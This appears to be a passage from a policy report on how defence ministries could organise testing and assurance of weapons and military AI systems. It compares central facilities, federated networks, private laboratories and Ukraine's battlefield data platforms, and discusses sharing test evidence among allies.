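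A flaw in a simulator can cause damage even when somebody finds it in time. GAO reported in 2021 that the F-35 programme office had found in August 2020 that its simulator did not fully represent the aircraft. Testers could not use it again until engineers had fixed it. In 2022, GAO wrote that full-rate production was more than ten years behind the original plan, largely because of problems developing the simulator. If twenty programmes had depended on that simulator, all of them would have had to wait or go ahead without the evidence.

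Putting the threat data in one place involves a similar trade-off. If twenty sites hold the same secret file and each has a 1% chance of a break-in, the file has an 18% chance of leaking, compared with 1% if only one site with the same protection holds it. But a central site would attract more determined attackers, and a break-in would expose much more because the site would hold files on every threat. The Defense Science Board also warns that digital engineering gives attackers more ways in.

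### Who runs it and who checks it

Whoever owns a facility decides whose tests go first and how to describe the results. The FAS memo would give the job of attacking models to CDAO's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team set up to speed the adoption of AI. Its members may be the best qualified people available, but they would be looking for faults in products that their own office wants to field. Britain has a different conflict of interest, because QinetiQ runs tests at 16 of the ministry's sites, according to Karner and colleagues, and also develops military technology.

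A ministry can limit favouritism by keeping the facility's managers separate from the programmes it tests, publishing the rules for priority, and letting suppliers see how long others waited. It should also let a programme team that is unhappy with a result request a second test elsewhere, as long as both results stay on the record.

Secrecy makes all this harder for outsiders to check. The F-35 case is somewhat reassuring, because GAO told the public that the simulator was inadequate without revealing the secret threats it modelled. However, GAO was reporting the programme office's own finding. Someone with technical skills and security clearance still has to compare a simulator with live data, as DOT&E did before the F-35's simulated missions. A national facility would need an outside body with the legal right to make that comparison and publish at least a summary.

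### Four ways to organise the testing

Shared testing can take place across several sites. In a federated network, owners keep their facilities but connect them through common rules and formats. Accredited private laboratories sell testing that follows a government standard. An army at war can also gather evidence from the battlefield.

| Design | Suits | Does not suit |
|---|---|---|
| One central site | Aircraft and jamming equipment that need secret threat models and expensive simulators | Drones whose software changes every week |
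| Federated network | Ships, vehicles and drones that need different kinds of sea, ground and weather | Ranking many suppliers on one identical test |
| Accredited private laboratories | Office software and language models that testers can run on unclassified data | Weapons that face secret threats |
| Battlefield evidence | Drones and detectors that have already passed earlier tests | First tests of a weapon, or a war against a different enemy |

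Britain's AI Model Arena comes closest to a central site, though it is a software platform. CSIS wants the ministry to make it permanent, with protected funding and secure facilities for secret tests. Its results would also become the baseline for monitoring a model in service, and a large enough change would trigger a new evaluation. The Arena would then be useful after purchase, when most of the changes that void an assurance case occur. However, Karner and colleagues note that AI is hard to test this way once it is part of a larger platform or system, so the Arena would not be enough on its own.

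Britain has also taken a first step towards a federated network. On 27 November 2026 the ministry launched its Test and Evaluation Marketplace, a website where suppliers can search for ranges, laboratories, digital services and experts. Military Technologies' *MOD opens online marketplace to help smaller firms find defence test ranges* (2026) reports that the listings cover defence, industry, universities and international partners, and include access to defence sites such as Porton Down. Suppliers then contact each provider to discuss their needs.

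The marketplace should help a start-up that does not know whom to ask. But it is only a directory, and two ranges listed on it may measure miss distance differently. The ministry could make results more comparable by requiring every listed provider to use the same report format. It could also publish current waiting times so that suppliers can choose ranges with shorter queues. It is too early to tell whether small firms get more tests through the site or only make more enquiries.

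### Private laboratories

Private testing may be quicker to start, because companies have already hired the staff. Some of Karner and colleagues' interviewees also thought it would be cheaper, at least at first, than building and maintaining test and simulation facilities inside government. The study draws on 15 interviews. Its focus on ways to expand the market is unsurprising, because a centre that works to make British industries more competitive supported the research.

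As a small example, police forces outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which subcontracted a private company. The intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there were few assurance companies to hire, and still do most of their assurance themselves. The defence ministry falls between these two approaches. Its interviewees praised "pockets of excellence" but described AI assurance there as immature, and several called outside help critical.

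The interviewees also explained why armed forces do not buy more assurance. Buyers cannot tell a good laboratory from a bad one because no certification exists. Laboratories often lack the training data and operational details they need to design a realistic test, and much of that information is secret. Short contracts discourage small firms from investing. There is also some distrust, and one interviewee said assurance done wholly "outside of Crown control" would not be trustworthy.

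A mixed arrangement addresses several of these points. The government would set the criteria and pass marks, outside laboratories would test against them, and the government would then check the system, either directly or through another laboratory. CSIS gives some of the details. It wants the ministry to publish what counts as adequate assurance at each of the five risk levels in its AI policy, and to add defence requirements to a planned civilian certificate. The ministry would then buy testing separately from the systems being tested.

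The last point may matter most. A supplier that chooses and pays its own laboratory will tend to favour a lenient one. Suppose a bad system has a 5% chance of passing at any laboratory. If the tests are independent, a supplier that tries five laboratories and shows the ministry only the best result has a 23% chance of getting a pass. The supplier loses that advantage when the ministry picks the laboratory and receives every result.

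Private laboratories could test many of the imaginary ministry's 360 low- and medium-risk systems, especially those with no secret data. This would leave government testers more time for the 40 that can kill people.

### Evidence from the battlefield in Ukraine

Combat can also change faster than a facility can model it. If an enemy modifies its vehicles every six weeks and engineers need twelve weeks to build and validate a new threat model, the model is two versions out of date by the time it is ready. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* describes front-line innovation cycles of months and sometimes weeks. Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their tanks, so an AI system trained on older images may no longer recognise them.

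Ukraine has turned its combat footage into something close to a national test facility. In January 2026, its defence-technology cluster, Brave1, opened the Dataroom, a secure platform where companies train and test models on visual and thermal images of aerial targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that the images cover different weather, times of day and sensors. The American company Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces, helped create the platform.

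Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported that Ukraine then offered battlefield data to its allies in March. The collection contains millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Developers send training and validation code to a secure platform, which runs it on the data. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, a ministry official says that developers cannot copy or extract the footage. The platform puts the premise about secret data into practice while giving foreign companies access.

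The footage is realistic in ways that a range cannot match, because the enemy is really trying to hide, but it is still an imperfect test set. Drones that were jammed or shot down early sent back few pictures, so the collection probably under-represents the hardest conditions. Vehicles hidden too well for people to see also go unlabelled. Companies train and validate models on the same platform, so its operators have to keep some recent footage out of training. They could train a model on footage up to May and test it separately on footage from June, July and August. How quickly its score fell would show how soon a test result should expire, which is otherwise largely guesswork.

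Foreign developers can also test whole systems through Brave1's "Test in Ukraine" scheme, launched in 2025. They can try drones, robots, AI and electronic warfare equipment in conditions close to combat and get feedback from front-line users. This feedback can reveal problems that a laboratory would miss, such as a screen that is unreadable in sunlight. But there is usually no control group, so a unit's praise for a new drone may reflect the skill of its pilots rather than the quality of the drone.

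The public figures measure activity more than accuracy. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's target-spotting tool runs on about 50,000 video streams. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says one company can automate 95% of the process of intercepting a drone, which is not the same as hitting 95% of drones. Neither source gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Ukrainian officials supplied most of these claims, and they have reason to attract partners.

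Battlefield tests also put people at risk if the system fails, including civilians it mistakes for soldiers. An army defending itself may reasonably accept a half-tested interceptor drone when the alternative is to let the attack through, but that does not justify the first trial of an autonomous weapon near a town. For a country at peace, Ukraine's data are a good supplement for systems meant to face Russian equipment, but a weak guide to a naval war in the Pacific.

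### What allies could share

Allies can share definitions, report formats and testing software with little risk. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has already published Bailo, its software for storing AI models and the records that describe them. Another country can use it without learning anything about GCHQ's own models.

Secret test data are harder to share, but Ukraine's arrangement would let allies use them without receiving copies. Suppose Norway holds radar images of vehicles in snow and Britain wants to buy a detector. Britain could send the detector to a secure Norwegian computer and get back only the test report. The supplier would need a guarantee that nobody could copy its model. Both governments would also have to protect the scores, since a table showing where a detector fails would be very useful to an enemy.

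Allies could also divide the work. If two countries plan to buy the same 20 systems, each could test ten and send the other the evidence. Each would apply its own pass marks and add trials only for conditions the other had left out. Norway, for example, might need to add trials in snow.

Sharing a simulator is less clearly a good idea. The American programme plans a smaller version of the Joint Simulation Environment for F-35 crews at RAF Lakenheath, an air base in England, according to Heckmann. Common simulators make it easier for crews to train together, but any flaw in them would affect the tests of every country that uses them. With two simulators built independently, testers can check one against the other. If each has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and if their results differed widely on the same 30 scenarios, testers would know what to examine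 in their next live flights. Allies would therefore do better to share scenarios and results widely, and to keep at least two sets of models.
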